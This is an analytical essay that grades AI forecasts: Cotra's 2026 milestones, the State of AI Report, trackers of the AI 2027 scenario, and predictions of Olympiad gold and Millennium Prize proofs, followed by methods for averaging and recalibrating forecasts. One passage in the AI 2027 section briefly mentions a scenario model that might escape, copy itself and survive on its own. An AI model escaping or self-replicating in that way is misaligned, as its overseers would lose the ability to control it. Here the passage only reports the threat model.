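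Cotra said she felt that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and a rough calculation supports this. Her probabilities imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. If the visual novel and the mathematics paper count, AI had done four, or 80% of the expected number, in about 61% of the time. That is 0.80/0.61 ≈ 1.3 times the expected pace.

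Because the list is so short, the grade for the prediction about the paper matters a lot. AI agents had proved new results, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. AI has since solved famous open problems, so the mathematical part is no longer in doubt.

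It is too early for a final Brier score. The score is 0.22 if those four tasks count as met and the other six as failed, but it falls to 0.10 if AI also completes the party and short film tasks by 31 December. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the expected score would be 0.16.

Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer differed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. Fable also classed the short film as done at first, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

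The standard for one task, playing Slay the Spire 2, changed slightly between the two posts. In January it was a top player's win rate, and in August it was the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. The change didn't affect the verdict, but it shows why graders should copy the original wording exactly.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. With under a month left, no company appears close to that.

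### The State of AI Report

The investment firm Air Street Capital ends its annual review of the field with about ten predictions for the following year. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% fully correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

The breakdown by subject covers predictions made up to 2024. The table groups the report's nine topics. The topic figures add up to 57 predictions, two fewer than the total for those years.

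| Group | Topics included | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Business | industry, hardware, investment | 22 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 57% |
| Government | policy, geopolitics | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 55% |
| Other | biology, safety, media | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 67% |

The report says its predictions about technology and the companies building it are better than its predictions about deals and governments. Its figures support this only weakly. The predictions scored 75% on industry and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, but the latter two had only four predictions each, so changing one verdict from miss to hit would add 25 points. In the larger groups, the gap between capability and business is only six points, and the "Research" label only approximates capability.

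Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadline. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Kurzweil would probably have graded the prediction "essentially correct".

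The authors never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict. But they don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check how surprising each prediction was. They say they choose unlikely events, which would make 57% impressive, though readers can't verify this.

They have the most room to be generous when awarding partial hits. Until 2024 they awarded no more than two a year. For the ten 2025 predictions, they awarded five partial hits and only two full hits. Counting each partial hit as half raises that year's score from 20% to 45%.

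Air Street Capital benefits if investors think that AI is doing well and that the firm can see what is coming, but its published record shows no obvious bias towards optimism. The firm's worst recent miss, by its own account, was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline, which was too pessimistic.

### Whether outsiders grade more harshly

*AI 2027* is a good test of whether authors grade themselves too kindly, because several outsiders have graded it too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months, a pace of 83%, compared with the authors' 65%. But this grade was too generous, since no model reached the predicted SWE-bench score even by December.

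*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) covers 53 predictions and, as of April 2026, lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its author wrote that most capability predictions were running late, yet marked only 4 of the 53 as behind. Many of the late ones are probably under "emerging", so the count makes the scenario look closer to schedule than the author's description does.

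The tracker's author also noticed that some dangers had appeared earlier than the scenario predicted. Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026, about a year before the scenario's fictional model, Agent-2, does something similar. FutureSearch made the same comparison, but noted that Mythos could not yet escape, copy itself and survive on its own, as Agent-2 possibly could.

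The scenario's authors therefore graded it at least as strictly as these two outsiders, whereas Kurzweil and Marcus graded themselves more leniently than outsiders did. Publishing numbers and a spreadsheet probably encouraged strictness, because anyone could recalculate the result. The authors also had little to lose from a low grade, since they had said from the start that they expected slower progress than the scenario described.

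Lifland and colleagues have an interest in finding fast progress, because it strengthens the case they made with their November forecast for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development. An outside check therefore matters more for their November estimate, which supports that case, than for their February grade, which went against it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study make that check difficult.

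## Mathematics, where many kinds of forecaster predicted the same events

The forecasters in earlier sections mostly answered different questions, so one group may have scored better than another only because its questions were easier. Mathematics allows a more direct comparison because bettors, superforecasters, subject experts, forecasting sites and enthusiasts made numerical forecasts for one or both of the same two events. These were an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an AI solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for the first correct solution to each.

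### Gold at the Olympiad

Olympiad contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, and two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. Google's 2024 system finished one point short of gold, but it took far longer than the contest allows.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given probabilities for this in November 2021, while arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold within the normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

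They staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits. Whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano soon backed away from that reading because neither man had thought about the question for long.

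Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is a play-money market on the same bet. Metaculus asked when harder versions of the event would happen. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* required an open-source system, and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) required a language model that the public could use.

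| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | early 2022 | 8% by 2025 | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | early 2022 | 16% by 2025 | 0.71 |
| Manifold | February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | 0.18, then 0.36 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold | July 2024 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | October 2024 | median July 2026 | stricter event |
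| Metaculus, public model | March 2025 | median December 2025 | stricter event |
| Manifold | shortly before the 2025 contest | 45% | 0.30 |

The superforecasters did worst, even though they had months after Minerva's result to revise their forecasts. The XPT's experts finished with almost the same forecast as Christiano. Yudkowsky did better than any of them, but he also put the chance of gold well below 50%.

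The early Manifold price probably reflects the views of only a handful of people, although it looks impressive. A single trader moved it from 58% to 40% and complained that the bet would tie up play money for years. Long-dated markets generally have this weakness, because traders have little reason to correct a price when they could bet the money on something that pays out sooner.

More surprisingly, the price was lower just before the 2025 contest than a year earlier, when Google's near miss had pushed it up to 69%. The rules may explain part of the fall, since Christiano had by then explained in detail what would count. For example, nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, and there would be no partial credit. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost despite the strict rules.

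Metaculus forecasters did rather well on dates. In early July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed median forecasts from related questions of January 2026 for a public model to reach gold and June 2026 for an open-source one. The systems that reached gold that month were neither public nor open-source, so it was reasonable to forecast that a public model would take a few months longer.

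#### How much luck was involved

Whether an AI wins gold also depends on which problems the organisers choose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, both companies could have missed gold with the same models, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have seemed reasonable for another year.

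Christiano had tried to get around this by also forecasting whether an AI would solve the single hardest problem, which he gave 4%. To avoid arguments, he decided in advance that problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 would count. The exception applied in 2024, when Google's system solved problem 6, the hardest for the human contestants, but failed problem 3. No AI solved the designated problem in 2025 either, so the 4% forecast held up. AI solved the hardest problem a year later, according to Cotra's list of forecasts for 2026.

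In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest told Christiano that his figures for gold and for the hardest problem were too close together. The commenter reasoned that a program can often solve geometry problems by turning them into algebra, and that two of those would already earn 14 points. The commenter was right about the gap, but the 2025 models reached gold by writing ordinary proofs in English, without any such program.

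Christiano attributed his error mainly to public progress in mathematics, which was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. His first reaction in 2021 had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate the same week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, but he thought a wish to stay consistent had held the final number down.

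People who knew AI well also made this mistake. Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's gold-medal result, was Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021 when he forecast that the best score on MATH in July 2025 would be 30%. He thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### What AI proved in 2026

Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The second to be solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proves that it can.

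The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. It showed that a fluid that starts at rest, has finite energy and is pushed by a smooth force can form a vortex that spins ever faster as its core shrinks. As far as physicists can tell, real water would not do this.

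OpenAI began with about 100 AI agents and ended with as many as 10,000 running at once. They found the proof in 88 hours. Writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) rated it the most important proof an AI had found yet, by a significant margin.

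People still played a part, with OpenAI's researchers passing key ideas between teams of agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The company also started work only after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) traces the rumour to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on related questions for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models.

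On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no value. It states that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why that matters: it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

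Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. No person could read that much code in a reasonable time, so the case for the proof rests on how people checked it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its mathematical library certified four things a day later:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis is the right one, as experts had already confirmed.
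- The code compiles, which dozens of people reproduced.
- The theorem at the end is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Several independent checkers accept every step, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check on university computers found that the result uses only Lean's three standard axioms and also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

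### Forecasts of a Millennium solution

The LEAP panel answered its question in 2025, after the Olympiad result or at most weeks before it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
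| An AI enthusiast | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | 60% |
| LEAP experts | AI substantially assists in a solution by 2030 | 20% |
| LEAP experts | the same by 2040 | 60% |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI solves one independently, published in a journal | median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |

The event in LEAP's question happened in September 2026. The experts had given it a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, so their Brier scores on those questions are 0.64 and 0.16. If their forecasts were consistent, they gave it at most a 20% chance by 2027, and their score on that question is at least 0.64. If their probability rose steadily from 2030 to 2040, it would have passed 50% in about mid-2038, nearly twelve years after the event. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter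 put it at 81% or more.

The enthusiast's forecast failed, with a Brier score of 0.36, but it missed the date by less than nine months, far less than the panel did. The two measures differ because the score on a yes-or-no question doesn't reflect how close the date was. An expert who had given 2025 a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025 on that question and still missed the date by a decade. This forecast doesn't show that enthusiasts are better guides, however. It is memorable because the event came soon afterwards, whereas many equally confident forecasts about jobs and superintelligence failed without being nearly right.

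The Metaculus median would be about nine years too late if either 2026 result counted. A strict judge could leave the question open, since people helped with both proofs and a proof checked in Lean is not yet a journal article. The question's wording was sensible in 2024, when nobody would have believed a machine's proof until referees had read it, but the outcome now depends as much on mathematicians' publishing habits as on AI's ability.

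OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, and the first solution arrived four days later. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Nobody recorded that expectation beforehand, but he had no obvious reason to understate the company's foresight.

### What mathematicians expected

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Fields medalist Terence Tao expected the problems he had seen to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, said that getting even one right would be well beyond the models of the day. The following month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%.

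That refuted Tao and Gowers less than it seemed to, because they had been commenting on particularly hard problems and the benchmark also contains many easier ones. But "several years" was too long on any fair reading, because 22 months after the launch an AI had settled a question far harder than anything in FrontierMath. The LEAP panel was cautious here as well. Only 23% of its experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to have essentially mastered the benchmark by the end of 2030.

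Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has documented his changes of mind better than most. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write first-rate research papers on its own by 2030. He offered three-to-one odds, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms as Besiroglu understood them. For him to win, AI must be able to produce number theory papers as good as those in the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, by March 2030. The AI gets no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge.

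After the Olympiad result in July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). The proof came 16 months later, though Litt had denied only that it was clearly coming. He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while research takes months or years, and he listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles. He added that some of these might be overcome soon, or might already have been.

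By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet. That month a group of mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten results from the mathematicians' own unpublished papers. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google's six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt said this was better than he had expected. In April, traders on Besiroglu's market gave AI a 63% chance.

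Neither of the two famous proofs clearly settles the bet. The Navier–Stokes result is not number theory, and it cost far more than the bet allows. Willison prices 300 billion tokens (the units of text a model produces) at $15 million, using OpenAI's public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million, 65 times the limit. The Riemann hypothesis is number theory, but Alpöge worked on it with Claude, and the result isn't a paper in the usual sense. Still, more than three years remain for costs to fall, and Litt seems right to expect defeat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in August he told a meeting at OpenAI's offices that there was a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

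The most accurate long-range forecast came from Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who worked on automated mathematics at Google and later at Elon Musk's xAI. He first aimed for a superhuman AI mathematician in 2029, but in 2024 he moved the date to 2026 and said even 2025 was possible. Whether he was right depends on what "superhuman" means. AI has now proved things that the best mathematicians tried and failed to prove, so for proving theorems, 2026 was about as good a guess as anyone made. But in the early summer of 2026, mathematicians still thought AI couldn't choose a direction for research.

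Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in April 2025 that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year. The ten unpublished results suggest that he was roughly right, since they span so many fields that few students could prove half of them in a week. His other forecast in the same remarks, that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, concerned a whole occupation rather than problem solving, and it was badly wrong.

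### Why progress was faster than the forecasts

In 2021 and 2022 forecasters had little to extrapolate from, so they relied on their sense of how hard the problems were. Christiano noted that AI for proving theorems had almost no trend and had attracted little investment. Forecasters were also judging models that had mostly learned by predicting text.

From about 2024, companies added much more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The marking must be reliable, which is possible in mathematics because many problems have a single numerical answer and Lean can check a whole proof. A model can therefore practise on huge numbers of problems without a person grading its work.

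A checker also helps after training, because one success among many failures is enough. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and the checker then picks out the good one. Without a checker, someone would have to find one correct proof among 2,999 convincing mistakes. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's agents shared their findings. But the calculation shows why an effort on this scale can pay off in mathematics when each single attempt is almost hopeless.

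Few forecasters in 2022 could have foreseen this. But by the time LEAP's experts answered, the new training method was public and o3 had been out for months, so they had less excuse for predicting the Millennium result for the late 2030s.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

The Straits Times notes that reinforcement learning is hard to perfect in creative writing, philosophy and ethics, where nobody can easily define a right answer. If automatic checking explains most of the speed of progress in mathematics, forecasts for those fields should not assume the same pace. The mixed results outside mathematics fit this explanation. METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations useless in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

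Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote its proofs in English, and three former medallists had to grade them by hand. Wei said the result required going beyond training on clear-cut, checkable rewards, and the company described the method as general. If so, part of the progress could spread to essays or legal work. But an Olympiad proof is still either right or wrong, and trained graders nearly always agree on which, whereas people disagree much more about whether a novel is good.

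In 2022 Christiano wrote that an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The difference between checkable and uncheckable work also shows up within mathematics. Tao worries that AI can now solve problems without anyone learning from the effort, and compares this to having a machine lift your weights at the gym. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 simpler claims and proves none of them, although the Lean code had already passed every check.

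## Which errors recur and how to weight a new forecast

Coming closest on the mathematics results of 2026, as Christian Szegedy did, is not enough reason to trust a person's next forecast. With enough forecasters, somebody will come close by luck, and people then remember the hit and forget the misses. Readers need to know how the forecasts in a record were selected before they can learn anything from it.

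### Why tallies mislead

People who collect predictions mostly collect striking ones, as Jessica Taylor did with bold claims on X. Forecasters also choose which of their own predictions to cite, usually in their own favour. Luu found that futurists with poor records rarely examined their misses and promoted their next predictions by citing a few hits, or predictions that vaguely resembled hits.

Some of the best-informed people don't make forecasts that can be scored. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because "the best they can do is tie".

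Distant predictions are missing too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasters had to predict the year AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question is among the 38 only because AI succeeded early.

The same thing happens with any deadline. Until the end of 2030, the prediction "AI will do this by 2030" can be proved right but not wrong, and the reverse is true of "AI will not do this by 2030". Suppose that at the start of 2026 somebody lists 100 things AI might do by the end of 2030, and that AI will do 40 of them, eight each year. An optimist predicts that AI will do all 100, and a sceptic predicts that it will do none.

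| Count at the end of | Settled | Optimist right | Sceptic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16 | 16 (100%) | 0 |
| 2029 | 32 | 32 (100%) | 0 |
| 2030 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) |

The optimist has a perfect record for nearly five years but loses at the deadline. Giving probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who correctly gave every item a 40% chance has a Brier score of 0.36 until the deadline, when it improves to the 0.24 they deserve.

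Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has a real list of this kind on Metaculus. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 possible threats to democracy in 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. No question could resolve as "no" before 31 December unless the event became impossible. Someone who had predicted every threat would therefore have looked very accurate in August, even though forecasters gave each remaining threat less than a 50% chance.

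A fairer early count compares the events so far with the number the forecasts implied by now. Bright Line Watch adjusts for the time left by assuming that the risk stays constant. If p is the probability for the whole period and f is the fraction of it that has passed, the chance that the event has already happened is

1 − (1 − p)^f.

If risk is constant over time, a 40% chance that an event happens within five years implies a 1 − 0.6^0.4 ≈ 18% chance that it happens within the first two. The forecaster in the example should then expect about 18 of the 100 events by that point, which is close to the actual 16. If AI progress is accelerating, risk is not constant, and a good forecaster would expect fewer than 18 events in the first two years.

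LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems needs this kind of caution. It already counts against the panel because AI succeeded years before 2030, but nobody can show yet whether the same experts were too optimistic on other questions about 2030.

### Errors that survive the selection

Contests that fix the questions and dates in advance avoid most of these problems. The earlier sections gave ten forecasts of percentage test scores from such contests: Hypermind's four for June 2022, its forecasts for MATH and MMLU in June 2023, and the AI Digest respondents' four for the end of 2025. Eight of the ten were too low, and the average error was −9 points. Forecasters therefore do seem to underestimate test scores in general, though SWE-bench Verified was an exception.

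The evidence for the opposite error, overestimating how much AI helps people in practice, comes from only two trials. Overconfident claims about whole occupations or general intelligence are easy to find, but nobody knows how common they are among all forecasts.

### Averaging forecasts and correcting their bias

The simplest way to use several people's forecasts is to average them. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the two usual formulas. One averages the probabilities pᵢ, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1:

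p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The other averages the log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), in the same way and converts the result back into a probability.

The choice of averaging method matters most for unlikely events. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours averaging the probabilities. That is clearly right if one of the two experts has the correct figure and nobody can tell which, but it doesn't always do best in tests on real forecasts. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reports that in one comparison, on a geopolitical tournament, the best method was to correct each person's forecast and then average the log-odds.

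Neither kind of average can remove an error that everybody shares. For that, Han and Budescu describe a correction with two parameters:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = γ ln(p / (1 − p)) + τ,

where p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. The parameter τ shifts every forecast up or down. If τ = ln 2 and γ = 1, the odds double, so 20% becomes 33%. The parameter γ stretches forecasts away from 50% when it is above 1. With γ = 2 and τ = 0, 20% becomes 6% and 80% becomes 94%.

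Combining political scientists' forecasts about American democracy and correcting them for pessimism made them more accurate. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 bad events that experts had assessed for Bright Line Watch. The experts gave them an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. Individual experts' raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20. Using the median expert forecast improved the score to 0.17, correcting each expert's pessimism improved it to 0.14, and doing both improved it to 0.10.

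The correction lowers a median forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, but hardly changes very high forecasts. It uses a flexible curve that Little fitted, but the formula above with γ ≈ 1.7 and τ ≈ −1.8 gives the same two figures and turns 90% into 88%. The experts were too pessimistic overall, but 13 of the 16 events they thought most likely, those with a median above 75%, happened. The curve seems to have been fitted and tested on the same 69 events, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

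Stretching is riskier than shifting. When the majority is wrong, stretching pushes the forecast further from the truth, as *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and stretching with γ = 2 would have lowered that to about 1 in 1,800.

### Whether an old correction still works

Han and Budescu tested whether a correction learned in one period helps in the next, using forecasts that economists made for the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017. The correction helped with forecasts for the current year, improving the average score for inflation from 0.090 to 0.061 and improving 79% of individual forecasts across all three economic indicators. For the year after next, it worsened the score for inflation from 0.275 to 0.365. A correction for a longer horizon has to be learned from older forecasts,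 because recent ones haven't resolved, and the world may have changed since the older ones were made.

We can roughly repeat the same test for AI using the benchmark contests. Treating a score as a probability in the same formula keeps the corrected forecast between 0% and 100%. Across Hypermind's six forecasts for 2022 and 2023, the odds calculated from the actual scores were 1.8 times those calculated from the forecasts (geometric mean). The results below apply that factor to the AI Digest medians for the end of 2025.

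| Benchmark | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Actual score | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 40.7% | −0.7 | +13.6 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 72.6% | −12.6 | +0.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 82% | −20.0 | −7.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +12.0 |

The correction would have reduced the average miss slightly, from 10.1 points to 8.3, but made two of the four forecasts worse. A correction based only on the famous forecasting failure on MATH in 2022 would have multiplied the odds by 7, raised the FrontierMath forecast to 82%, and more than doubled the average miss.

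The factor of 1.8 would also have improved the LEAP experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. It raises their 14% to 22%, still well below the 33% that GPT-5.2 reached soon after they answered. It therefore seems worth making a modest correction based on several questions, rather than a large one based on the most memorable miss.

### Weighting people by their past scores

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving better forecasters more influence. Each expert gives ranges for the quantity of interest and for about ten calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In the usual version, the expert gives five values for each question, which they think the answer has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into six intervals, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the actual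 answers.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch as

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i and sᵢ is the share that did. The accuracy score C is the chance of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's ranges were right. The expert's weight is then

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise,

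where I measures how narrow the ranges are and α is a cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Hypermind's 2021 forecasts make a simple example. Two of the four results fell outside the 90% ranges, so with only two intervals, "inside" and "outside",

r = 8 × (0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1)) ≈ 4.1,

which gives C ≈ 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.05 these forecasters would have no influence at all, and with 0.01 they would keep some. Four questions are far too few for such a decision, and Cooke says that even ten can only identify gross differences between experts.

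There is fairly good evidence for weighting experts by their past scores in technical fields, including studies of volcanic eruptions and invasive fish. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by past score beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. The weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, though they were slightly less well calibrated on new questions than the equally weighted ones.

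Cooke also checked whether some experts are really better than others by shuffling the answers among the members of each of 58 panels 1,000 times. The real panels generally differed from the shuffled ones by more than chance, though in a fifth to a quarter of the studies the differences may have been noise. Cooke was testing his own method, but *Expert Elicitation* suggests why some weighting is needed. Fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies passed the accuracy test, so an equal average gives most of the weight to experts with unreliable ranges.

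Ten calibration questions per person are rarely available in AI forecasting. *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, published in Resources, points out that science and engineering panels lack the thousands of forecasters and years of data that current-events tournaments have. AI panels also have the problem that one year of fast progress can decide many of their questions at once.

### How strongly four AI results favour the experts

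The XPT's AI questions show how much this matters. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad gold. If the four outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by the product of their probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters':

(0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) / (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65 to 1.

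Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should then give the experts 65 times as much weight. But all four outcomes may reflect one surprise, that AI progressed faster than expected. If so, they should count only once, at the typical ratio for a single question, which is 65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8, or about 3 to 1.

The right ratio is probably between the two. The same few models raised all three test scores, so 65 to 1 is much too high. But the Olympiad result came three years after the tournament and depended partly on new training methods, so good scores on MATH didn't guarantee it. If the four outcomes amount to n separate surprises, the ratio is 2.8ⁿ. Counting the test scores as one surprise and the Olympiad result as another gives about 8 to 1, which seems reasonable.

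Even that is somewhat generous to the experts, because the Olympiad question is included only because AI succeeded early. Without that question, the ratio for independent outcomes falls from 65 to 17. The figures for the tests also seem to be the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a group would do better in the calculation by expecting absurdly high scores.

### Whether accuracy carries over to other questions

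Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared specialists' forecasts inside and outside their own fields, mostly for one, three or five years ahead. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than well-informed outsiders. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

Tetlock later returned to questions he had first asked in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long range subjective probability* covers two things that change slowly, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting border changes. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which of the two expertise would help with.

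Luu's review of futurists also found that people with one big idea did badly, and Luu had nearly finished it before reading other evaluations. Unlike Tetlock's, Luu's accurate predictors had deep knowledge of the industry they wrote about. But the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about the inaccurate ones, because Luu chose the accurate predictors from memory and took the others from Wikipedia's list of futurists.

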